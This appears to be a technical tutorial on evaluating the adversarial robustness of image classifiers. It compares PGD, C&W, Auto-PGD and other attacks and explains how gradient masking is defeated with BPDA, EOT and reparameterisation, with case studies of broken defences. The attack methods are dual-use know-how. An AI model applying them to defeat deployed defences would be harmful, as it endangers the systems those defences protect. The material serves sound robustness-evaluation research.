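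A few models on which cross-entropy fails almost completely can inflate such averages. One model in the study kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under Auto-PGD with a targeted loss. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 29 models from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, where such failures are less likely. Ten of the models were for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and eleven for ImageNet. The limit was 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The table gives average accuracies. Every attack except AutoAttack ran for 100 steps.

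| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.5% | 41.1% | 56.7% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 70.4% | 41.1% | 56.4% |
| PGD, C&W loss | 68.6% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Auto-PGD, C&W loss | 68.4% | 38.2% | 55.6% |
| Probability Margin Attack | 67.5% | 37.0% | 53.7% |
| AutoAttack, about 4,900 steps | 67.4% | 36.8% | 53.5% |

Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD changed the averages by at most 0.3 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the C&W loss lowered them by 2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100. Most of the one-point difference on ImageNet came from a single model, labelled "Mixing". On the ImageNet models, Auto-PGD was stronger with cross-entropy than with the C&W loss in six of eleven cases, so neither loss is always better.

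Xie and colleagues introduced the Probability Margin Attack, a first-order attack that maximises $p_{\max} - p_y$, the largest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It optimises only one of these probabilities for the first 25 steps, and it reduces its step size as it runs. With the same number of gradients, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points more than PGD on cross-entropy did. PGD with its usual loss is therefore not the strongest first-order attack, even on adversarially trained models with no obvious defect.

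This result seems to conflict with Carlini and Wagner's finding that differences of probabilities make poor objectives. The gradient of the new loss suggests an explanation:

$$\nabla(p_{\max}-p_y) = p_y\,\nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{\max}\,\nabla(\log p_{\max})$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient in the first term and the factor $p_{\max}$ in the second are both close to zero, so the attack has little gradient to follow. Carlini and Wagner attacked normally trained networks, which are often this confident. Adversarially trained networks usually aren't, so both terms remain useful. The formula then combines lowering the correct class's probability with raising that of its strongest rival.

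### Equal budgets and different implementations

A comparison of attacks is fair only if they use similar amounts of computation. The table gives $\ell_\infty$ scores from Cinà and colleagues' equal-budget benchmark for two CIFAR-10 networks. An attack that matched the smallest known change on every image would score 100%. Where several software libraries implement the same attack, the table gives the lowest and highest scores.

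| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.2% | 60.3% |
| C&W | 42.3–61.0% | 81.1–94.9% |
| PGD | 77.4–96.9% | 94.6–97.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 93.2–99.0% | 63.5–98.7% |

The table leaves out one Auto-PGD implementation that stopped after a single forward pass. On the adversarially trained network, the best versions of C&W, PGD and Auto-PGD were within four points of one another, which supports the idea that competent first-order attacks reach similar results. The gaps between implementations of the same attack were often larger. Auto-PGD's results varied by 35 points on the adversarially trained network, and PGD's by almost 20 on the undefended one.

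Some of these gaps come from default settings. One library's version of Auto-PGD ran five random starts instead of one, which used up the budget before it could search smaller perturbation limits. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under $\ell_\infty$ and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy by default, while the other version used a different loss. A report that a model "resists PGD" therefore means little unless it also gives the loss, step size, number of steps and software version.

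Attacks with similar success rates can also succeed on different images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares attacks that may change only a few pixels, giving each 10,000 iterations or queries. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the GRS attack succeeded on 455 inputs where the sAA attack failed, and the reverse happened on 263. Across four robust ImageNet models, the counts were 90 and 60. GRS was stronger overall, but a model that withstood it on a given image could still fail under sAA.

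Xie and colleagues measured the combined effect of such differences for ordinary $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They started with the Probability Margin Attack on the ten CIFAR-10 models, then added 16 other gradient-based attacks and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. Together, the 16 extra attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 points on nine of the models, but by 1.36 points on the tenth, the "Mixing" model. This is better evidence for a form of universality than the original restart experiment, because it compares attacks that use different losses, step rules and starting strategies. It supports the view that, on these models, a strong first-order attack succeeds on nearly every image that other known first-order attacks do, although the strong attack here was the Probability Margin Attack rather than PGD with cross-entropy.

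### What a PGD result supports

When gradients are informative, a well-run PGD test gives a fairly close estimate of accuracy under other known first-order attacks at the same norm and limit. For 27 of Xie and colleagues' 29 models, accuracy was 2.0 to 5.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100-step PGD with cross-entropy. The gap was 6.9 points for the CIFAR-10 "Mixing" model and 9.2 points for the ImageNet one. An accuracy of 70% under PGD would usually correspond to about 65% to 68% under the stronger test. Accuracy may fall further for a new defence, because RobustBench ranks models by accuracy under strong attacks, so models that do well only under PGD are unlikely to reach the top.

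FGSM should rarely do better than such a PGD test. An attack on the C&W loss may lower accuracy by a few more points, so running PGD with both losses can tighten the estimate with little extra effort.

Gaps of this size can change rankings. Under PGD with cross-entropy, the "Mixing" model was the most robust of the ten CIFAR-10 models, at 74.96%. Under AutoAttack it came third, at 68.06%. Differences of one or two points under PGD are therefore weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

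A PGD result for one norm also gives little indication of the distances that the standard C&W attack will find under another. Even a guarantee against every $\ell_\infty$ change of up to 8/255 would cover all $\ell_2$ changes only up to length 0.031, about a sixteenth of the common $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5.

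## Gradient masking: how one defect defeats all three attacks

A PGD result is evidence about other first-order attacks only if the model's gradients are informative. FGSM, PGD and C&W all use the same logit gradients, so a defence that makes those gradients uninformative can defeat all three at once.

### Masking, obfuscation and real robustness

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The label is constant over whole regions, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. Adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them on a smoothed version of the classifier. In general, a model masks its gradients when adversarial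 examples exist but following the gradients doesn't lead to them.

Training can also produce masking. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a limit of 0.15, then attacked it with FGSM at 0.3. The attack succeeded on 10.1% of images when it used the network's own gradients and on 38.5% when it used those of a substitute network trained to imitate the original's labels. The attacker with less information did better, so the original network's gradients were a poor guide. When they trained the network at a limit of 0.3 instead, the success rates were 0.9% with its own gradients and 1.3% with the substitute's.

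*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses "obfuscated gradients" for a narrower case, in which masking follows necessarily from how a defence is constructed. A nearest-neighbour classifier fits this definition, but the FGSM-trained network doesn't, because its architecture is ordinary and the masking comes from its learned weights. A designer may obfuscate gradients unintentionally by adding a component for another reason.

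Small gradients alone aren't evidence of masking. Suppose an attacker may change each of two inputs by up to 1, starting from 0, and the margin is $0.5 - 0.1x_1 - 0.1x_2$. The gradient is small but accurate, and the lowest margin the attacker can reach is 0.3, so no adversarial example exists within the limit. Rescaling the logits also changes the size of the gradient without changing the labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines masking by direction: the local gradient doesn't usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples.

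### A rounding layer

The two-input model on which FGSM failed and PGD succeeded has the margin

$$m(x) = 0.5 - x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 3\max(0,\ x_1 - 0.6)$$

Suppose that a defender adds a layer $r$ that rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.01 before the model sees them. By the chain rule, the gradient of the defended margin is

$$\nabla_x\, m(r(x)) = J_r(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_u m(u)\big|_{u=r(x)}$$

where $J_r$ is the matrix of derivatives of the rounded inputs with respect to the original ones. Rounding is a staircase function. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the halfway points, so $J_r$ is zero except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. However informative $\nabla_u m$ is, the attacker receives zero.

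| Attack from (0, 0), limit 1 for FGSM and PGD | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Moves to (1, 1) and fails | Stays at (0, 0) |
| PGD, step 0.25 | Succeeds at the second step | Stays at (0, 0) |
| C&W | Finds a change of length 0.498 | Stays at (0, 0) for every $c$ |

When the gradient is zero, FGSM and PGD don't move the input, because they step along the gradient's sign, which is also zero. C&W's distance term still has a correct gradient, but it only pulls the point back towards the original input. Raising $c$ doesn't help, because $c$ multiplies the gradient of the misclassification term, which is zero.

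Rounding does not remove the adversarial examples. The point $(0.6, 1)$ has a margin of −0.2 with or without it. The nearest adversarial example is slightly closer with rounding, at a distance of about 0.495, because rounding moves some points just short of the boundary across it.

PGD with random starts would eventually succeed here. The misclassified strip covers about 7.5% of the allowed square, so at least one of 20 random starts would land in it 79% of the time. But PGD would only be guessing at random, since it never moves from where it starts. With 3,072 inputs, adversarial examples normally make up far too small a share of the allowed region for guessing to find them.

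A different loss wouldn't help either, because rounding makes the input gradient of every logit zero. FGSM, PGD and C&W therefore fail for the same reason, and their failures aren't three independent pieces of evidence that the model is robust. Suppose each attack misses a vulnerable model's adversarial examples 10% of the time. All three would miss together 0.1% of the time if the misses were independent, but 10% of the time if every miss came from a masked gradient, in which case the second and third attacks would find nothing that the first missed.

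Rounding also occurs in models not designed as defences. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavily quantised networks, which store numbers with few bits to save memory, can appear to resist gradient attacks because of this rounding.

### Non-differentiable steps and BPDA

Athalye and colleagues call gradients "shattered" when they don't exist or are incorrect. The usual cause is a non-differentiable operation such as rounding, but numerical errors can have the same effect. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), for example, traces zero gradients in trained ballot-reading networks to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

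Their repair is the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defended model as it is on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the derivative of the troublesome component with that of a similar, differentiable function. If the component $g$ changes its input only slightly, the identity function will do, and the estimate is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

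The attacker thus takes the classifier's gradient at the processed input and applies it to the original one.

On the rounded example, BPDA with the identity gives a gradient of $(-1, -0.1)$ at the start, and all three attacks produce the same results as they did without the rounding layer. PGD with a step of 0.25 moves to $(0.25, 0.25)$ and then to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the margin is −0.05. C&W with $c = 1$ finds a change of length 0.498. FGSM moves to $(1, 1)$ and fails because it steps over the bend in the margin, which BPDA does not remove.

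One of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in this way was thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They tested it with an attack of their own for discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in

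$$\hat\tau_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

for level $k$ of $l$. Rounding this value up gives back the original code, but the value itself changes smoothly as $x$ rises above $k/l$. With the new gradients, accuracy fell to 1% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

The masking also made adversarial training less effective. When the designers trained the encoded network on examples from their own attack, it appeared to keep 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that ordinary adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the gap to the weak attack used in training, which gave the network little chance to adapt to stronger ones.

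The replacement must usually apply only to the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues also tried replacing the component on both passes, which amounts to attacking a different model and transferring the result. This attack was much less effective against thermometer encoding and failed completely against another defence. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong at each step, so it often needs more steps than usual.

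### Randomness and averaged gradients

Some defences change the input or the network at random each time they classify an image. Backpropagation then gives the correct gradient for one random draw, but the next draw may have a very different one. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients. Their repair is expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the randomness. If $t$ is a random transformation,

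$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker draws $k$ transformations at every step and averages their gradients.

Suppose the derivative for one colour value averages 0.1 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the variation is roughly normal, a single draw has the right sign 63% of the time. An average of 10 draws has the right sign 85% of the time, and an average of 100 draws has it more than 99.9% of the time.

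One randomised defence resizes each ImageNet photograph to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then pads it at a random position to 331, which gives 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers attacked a small, fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on a larger set as computationally impossible. EOT draws new combinations at each step, so it doesn't have to cover them all. Athalye and colleagues used it to reduce accuracy to 0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

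Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off neurons in each layer. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step, which reduced its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers close to zero, making the gradients explode.

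### Long computations and reparameterisation

The gradient through a chain of operations is a product of their derivatives. If each of 100 rounds multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows to almost 14,000 times that size. Defences that process an image repeatedly before classifying it can therefore have vanishing or exploding gradients even though every step is differentiable.

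Defense-GAN, for example, uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image resembling the training data. To classify an input, it searches by gradient descent for the $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is closest to the input, then passes that image to the classifier. An attacker who backpropagates through the whole search gets poor gradients. When the defence's designers ran C&W this way with no limit on the size of the change, it succeeded on at most 30% of inputs, although a working attack with no limit should always succeed.

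Reparameterisation avoids the search. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, and optimises $z$ instead of the image. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and the attack solves

$$\min_{z}\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that is low when the label is wrong. This has the same form as the C&W objective, with the generator in place of the $\tanh$ function that keeps pixel values valid. The gradient passes through the generator once instead of through the whole search. Athalye and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image, with changes about one and a half times as large as those for the undefended classifier.

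These examples would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest image, but they didn't defeat the real one. Its imperfect search changes even images that the generator produced, which is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 55%. Reparameterisation has weaker experimental support than the other two repairs because in their study it worked only against an idealised defence.

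Attackers can sometimes shorten the chain instead. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner et al., 2025) reported that compressing and decompressing an image several times in a row made compression a much stronger defence. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel et al., 2025) later traced most of this gain to gradient masking. Accuracy dropped significantly when the attack was computed through fewer rounds than the defence used.

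All these repairs still use gradients. EOT averages input gradients, BPDA uses the classifier's gradient at a processed input, and reparameterisation follows a gradient in different variables. They can also use PGD's update rule or C&W's objective unchanged. If a repaired attack succeeds where the standard one failed, the problem was the gradient the standard attack used.

### The defences accepted at ICLR 2018

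Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, to find out how common the problem was. They excluded two with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed only black-box robustness, which left nine. Seven of these relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other, Defense-GAN, partly.

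| Defence | Data | What spoiled the gradient | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Non-differentiable encoding | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random steps | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Search for nearest neighbours | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Randomness | 0% |
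| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No masking found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | No masking found | 15% |

The limit was 0.031 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm for most rows and 0.015 for cascade adversarial training. Input transformations and Defense-GAN had $\ell_2$ limits, so the rows can't be read as a ranking.

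Attacks on several defences needed a combination of repairs. Among the input transformations, Athalye and colleagues bypassed JPEG compression with BPDA, using the identity function, and random cropping with EOT. Two other transformations were random and non-differentiable, so attacking them required both methods. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby. Its designers had claimed 46% accuracy and argued that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation made an attack through the whole defence impractical. BPDA avoided both problems and reduced accuracy to 9%.

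Local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input's distances to its neighbours are distributed, is a slightly unfair example because it was proposed for studying and detecting adversarial examples, not as a full defence. The researchers who proposed it tried to evade the detector by adding its score to the attack's loss, and failed every time. The gradient of that score is computed as if the current neighbours were fixed, although they change as the input moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and instead raised the model's confidence in the wrong label. The detector classified 97% of the resulting examples as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

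Adversarial training was the strongest defence that survived. Its 47% accuracy under attack is close to what Mądry and colleagues had reported, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't find an attack that contradicted the original claims. Cascade adversarial training, which trains a second network partly on adversarial examples from a first, also kept roughly its claimed accuracy. That claim was modest, since ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

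Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but later defences had a similar record. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020, using adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. Adversarial training still holds up in such tests, although it scales poorly to large models.

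### A fully differentiable defence with misleading gradients

A tester can't rule out gradient masking by checking a defence's code for non-differentiable, random or very long computations. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a defence that masks gradients but has none of these features. The defence is an ordinary classifier with a small denoising network in front of it. The denoiser is fully differentiable, and it has a skip connection, which carries the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients to flow.

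They trained the combination on PGD examples for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate. They kept the classifier's weights fixed, so only the denoiser could change. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 classifier on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. FAB-T is a first-order attack that, like C&W, looks for the smallest successful change.

| Attack | Classifier alone | With the denoiser |
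|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 0% | 88% |
| Auto-PGD and FAB-T | – | 75% |
| PGD with BPDA, 10 steps, 5 restarts | – | 0% |

For BPDA, Boytsov and colleagues treated the denoiser as the identity function and used the gradient of the classifier alone. With this gradient, PGD fooled the classifier on every image, up from almost none, in a fifth as many steps. The same training recipe worked on all three datasets they tried and on several types of classifier. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with the denoiser kept 79% accuracy under PGD, 48% under Auto-PGD and FAB-T, and 0% under BPDA.

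The denoiser can be close to the identity and still spoil the gradient, because two functions can have almost the same values and very different derivatives. For example, $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, yet its derivative, $1 + 5\cos(5000x)$, ranges from −4 to 6 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. Boytsov and colleagues don't show that their denoiser works this way, but its training rewarded it for making PGD fail, and a small ripple in the function may be easier to learn than real robustness.

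This is gradient masking but not obfuscation in the strict sense, because the same architecture with different weights could have informative gradients.

Models falsely appeared even more robust when the classifier had already been adversarially trained. With a classifier trained at 2/255, accuracy was 95.2% on unaltered images and 92.4% after Auto-PGD with two losses, and adding FAB-T didn't lower it further. Adversarial examples that Boytsov and colleagues made on the classifier alone reduced accuracy to 15.2%. They then built an ensemble that picks one of three such models at random for each query. It kept 90.8% accuracy under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random defences, but only 18.2% under examples made without the denoisers. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the time had 71.1% under AutoAttack, so a tester relying on the 90.8% figure would have taken the ensemble for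 a large advance.

### Recent defences

*Keep It Real* (Räber et al.) tested compression models as a defence for an ImageNet classifier. One of them, Hyperprior, is a neural network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. With this defence, PGD at 8/255 barely lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 78.73% on unaltered images to 78.72%. BPDA lowered it to 3.18% with the identity function as the stand-in for Hyperprior, and to 0.02% with a better stand-in, a separate network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

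They also replaced the gradient through Hyperprior with random noise and ran PGD for 400 steps. Accuracy was 78.74%, compared with 79.18% when PGD used the true gradient. Backpropagation returned the correct derivative, but that derivative was no more useful to the attacker than noise.

Räber and colleagues got different results for another compression model, CRDR. In its most realistic setting, CRDR fills in plausible detail so that the reconstruction resembles a natural photograph. At 8/255, accuracy was 23.92% under PGD with the true gradient, 26.64% with the trained stand-in and 50.77% with the identity. The true gradient gave the strongest attack, and they conclude that the remaining robustness isn't due to masking. But these attacks ran for only ten steps. With 400, accuracy fell to 6.46%, which leaves little robustness at this limit.

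"Ensemble everything everywhere", a defence from 2024, combines randomness with an awkward final step. It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and collects predictions from several layers of the network. Its combining rule, CrossMax, rescales these predictions and takes the third-highest score for each class. The defence attracted attention partly because attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, which researchers had associated with robust models. Zhang and colleagues took it apart in stages, testing 100 images from each dataset at 8/255:

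| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, with a mean in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues built the adversarial examples on a version of the model that takes a simple mean instead, then tested them on the real defence. Replacing the component on both the forward and backward passes worked well here, unlike with thermometer encoding. Even plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps, each with new random noise, provided some of the averaging that EOT does by design.

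Software can also spoil gradients even when the defence has no unusual features. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the adversarial change too. MimicDiffusion, a variant, starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. This guidance is itself a gradient, so calculating how the input affects the result requires differentiating a gradient, which standard software doesn't do by default. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found in *DiffBreak* that the original tests had therefore attacked MimicDiffusion without meaningful gradients.

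The original paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attack. After restoring the missing gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73%, counting an image as misclassified if any of 128 purified copies got a wrong label. Part of this drop comes from the stricter count, since the defence normally purifies an image once. With a majority vote over the copies instead, accuracy was still only 25.78%. Although the attack needs second derivatives inside the defence, it is first-order by the definition used here, because it uses only the first derivative of the final loss with respect to the input.

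### When the stand-in misleads

BPDA can itself overstate robustness if the stand-in is poor. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the identity version works fairly well on purifiers that leave an image nearly unchanged, such as blurring filters and JPEG compression, but much less well on diffusion models, which alter even clean images substantially.

Kassis and colleagues compared BPDA with exact gradients on two diffusion defences for CIFAR-10, counting an image as misclassified if any of ten purified copies was. The two defences kept 32.81% and 27.73% accuracy under BPDA, but 17.19% and 7.03% under exact gradients. The gap was larger for a purifier based on an energy model, a network that gives likely images a low score. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) reports 54.90% accuracy for this purifier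 under the original test with BPDA and EOT, and 6.08% with the full gradient.

Testers used approximations for these defences largely because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory for a long purification. Checkpointing stores only some of these results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, which takes longer but uses less memory. This makes exact gradients practical for many purifiers, so an attacker needs BPDA only where no useful derivative exists. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests its defences this way, with an attack that differentiates exactly through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression.

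## Defects that stop one attack and spare another

A defence that spoils the logit gradients can stop FGSM, PGD and C&W together. An attack can also fail when the logit gradients are sound, because of its loss, its number of steps or rounding error. The attacks then tend to disagree, and changing one component at a time shows where the defect is. If PGD fails with cross-entropy but succeeds with the C&W loss and the same steps, the problem is the loss. If FGSM fails where PGD succeeds with the same loss, one step wasn't enough. If dividing all the logits by a constant makes the attack succeed, the likely cause is rounding error.

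### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to test, trains two networks of the same architecture in turn. During both rounds of training, softmax divides the logits by a constant $T$, called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even. The first network learns from ordinary labels, and the second learns from the first network's probabilities, such as 80% "seven" and 20% "one" for an ambiguous digit. The second network then classifies new inputs with $T$ set back to 1. In tests by the defense's designers, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. On MNIST, the rate fell as the temperature rose, from 91% at $T=1$ to 24% at $T=5$ and 0.5% at $T=100$.

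Carlini and Wagner traced the effect to the size of the logits. A network trained at $T=100$ needs logits about 100 times larger to make equally confident predictions. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. At $T=1$, logits of that size saturate softmax, so one class gets a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others get probabilities that are usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero.

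The cross-entropy gradient then disappears too. In the formula $\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, the derivative of the second term with respect to any logit $z_i$ is $p_i$, and the first term contributes −1 for the correct class. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Once $p_y$ rounds to 1 and the other probabilities round to 0, the loss multiplies every logit gradient by zero, however large and informative it is.

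The logit difference in the C&W attack has coefficients of 1 and −1 at any confidence. Using this difference, Carlini and Wagner fooled the distilled networks on 100% of images under all three norms. With random targets, distillation raised the average $\ell_2$ change needed from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But with the easiest target, an average of 0.36 was enough on CIFAR-10, below the common limit of 0.5.

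The older L-BFGS attack also worked again when Carlini and Wagner changed only its loss, so its optimiser hadn't caused the failure. Another earlier attack, however, failed on distilled networks even when it used logits instead of softmax outputs. It picks pixels by their effect on all the logits and treats every logit as equally important. It therefore rejects a change that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same change raises the least likely class's logit by 15, although the second increase makes no difference to the label.

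Dividing a distilled network's logits by the temperature $T$ before softmax restores FGSM's gradient, but the attack still failed, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. FGSM also needs the loss to be nearly linear over the whole step, so distilled networks may have a second defect that a better loss doesn't fix.

### Multiplying the logits by 1,000

The two-input example shows how the choice of loss and the number of steps can cause separate failures. If both logits are 1,000 times larger, every label stays the same and the margin becomes

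$$M = 1000\,\big(0.5 - x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 3\max(0,\ x_1-0.6)\big)$$

With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{M}}\,\nabla M$$

At $(0,0)$, $M$ is 500 and the fraction is about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computed gradient is zero, and FGSM and PGD stay at $(0,0)$.

Saturation stops FGSM and PGD only through rounding. In exact arithmetic, they would take the same steps as before, because the gradient would still point the right way and a sign step ignores its size. An attack that uses the size of the gradient has trouble even without rounding. For example, if the C&W attack used this cross-entropy as its $f$, it would need an extremely large $c$ to get started.

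With the C&W loss, the gradient at the start is $(1000, 100)$. PGD moves to $(0.25, 0.25)$ and then to $(0.5, 0.5)$, where $M = -50$ and the label is wrong. The full C&W attack again finds a change of length 0.498, though the smallest $c$ that works is now 0.00099 instead of 0.99. FGSM still steps over the misclassified strip and fails, because the new loss doesn't shorten its step.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

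Croce and Hein took a CIFAR-10 network from a defence based on controlling level sets, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss each time, with a perturbation limit of 0.031. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a network from the same defence had an accuracy of 81.30% on unaltered images, 79.12% under PGD with cross-entropy, 40.07% under PGD with the C&W loss and 39.77% under AutoAttack. The change of loss therefore accounted for nearly the whole gap between PGD with cross-entropy and AutoAttack.

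The C&W loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient as well. They therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$, and it is still $-0.5$ if the logits are 5,000, 3,000 and 1,000. Dividing by the gap between the two largest logits wouldn't work, because the loss would then equal $-1$ at every correctly classified point and its gradient would be zero.

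In Croce and Hein's comparison of 43 models, Auto-PGD left an average accuracy of 48.53% with the DLR loss, about one point less than with the C&W loss. On individual models, the C&W loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. DLR's scale invariance doesn't guarantee the strongest attack, though. When Yu and colleagues tested the level-set network, PGD left 45.10% accuracy with the DLR loss, about five points more than with the C&W loss.

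Losses normally disagree by a few points, but a gap of 39 points is much harder to explain without a defect.

### Networks trained on single-step examples

Training on FGSM or similar examples can produce a network that resists one-step attacks but fails against attacks that take several steps. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on examples from a one-step attack that targets the least likely class. The table gives the network's accuracy, with perturbation limits in colour levels out of 255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was about 77%.

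| Attack | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated small steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At $\epsilon = 16$, training raised accuracy under the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, but under repeated steps only from 0.7% to 1.5%.

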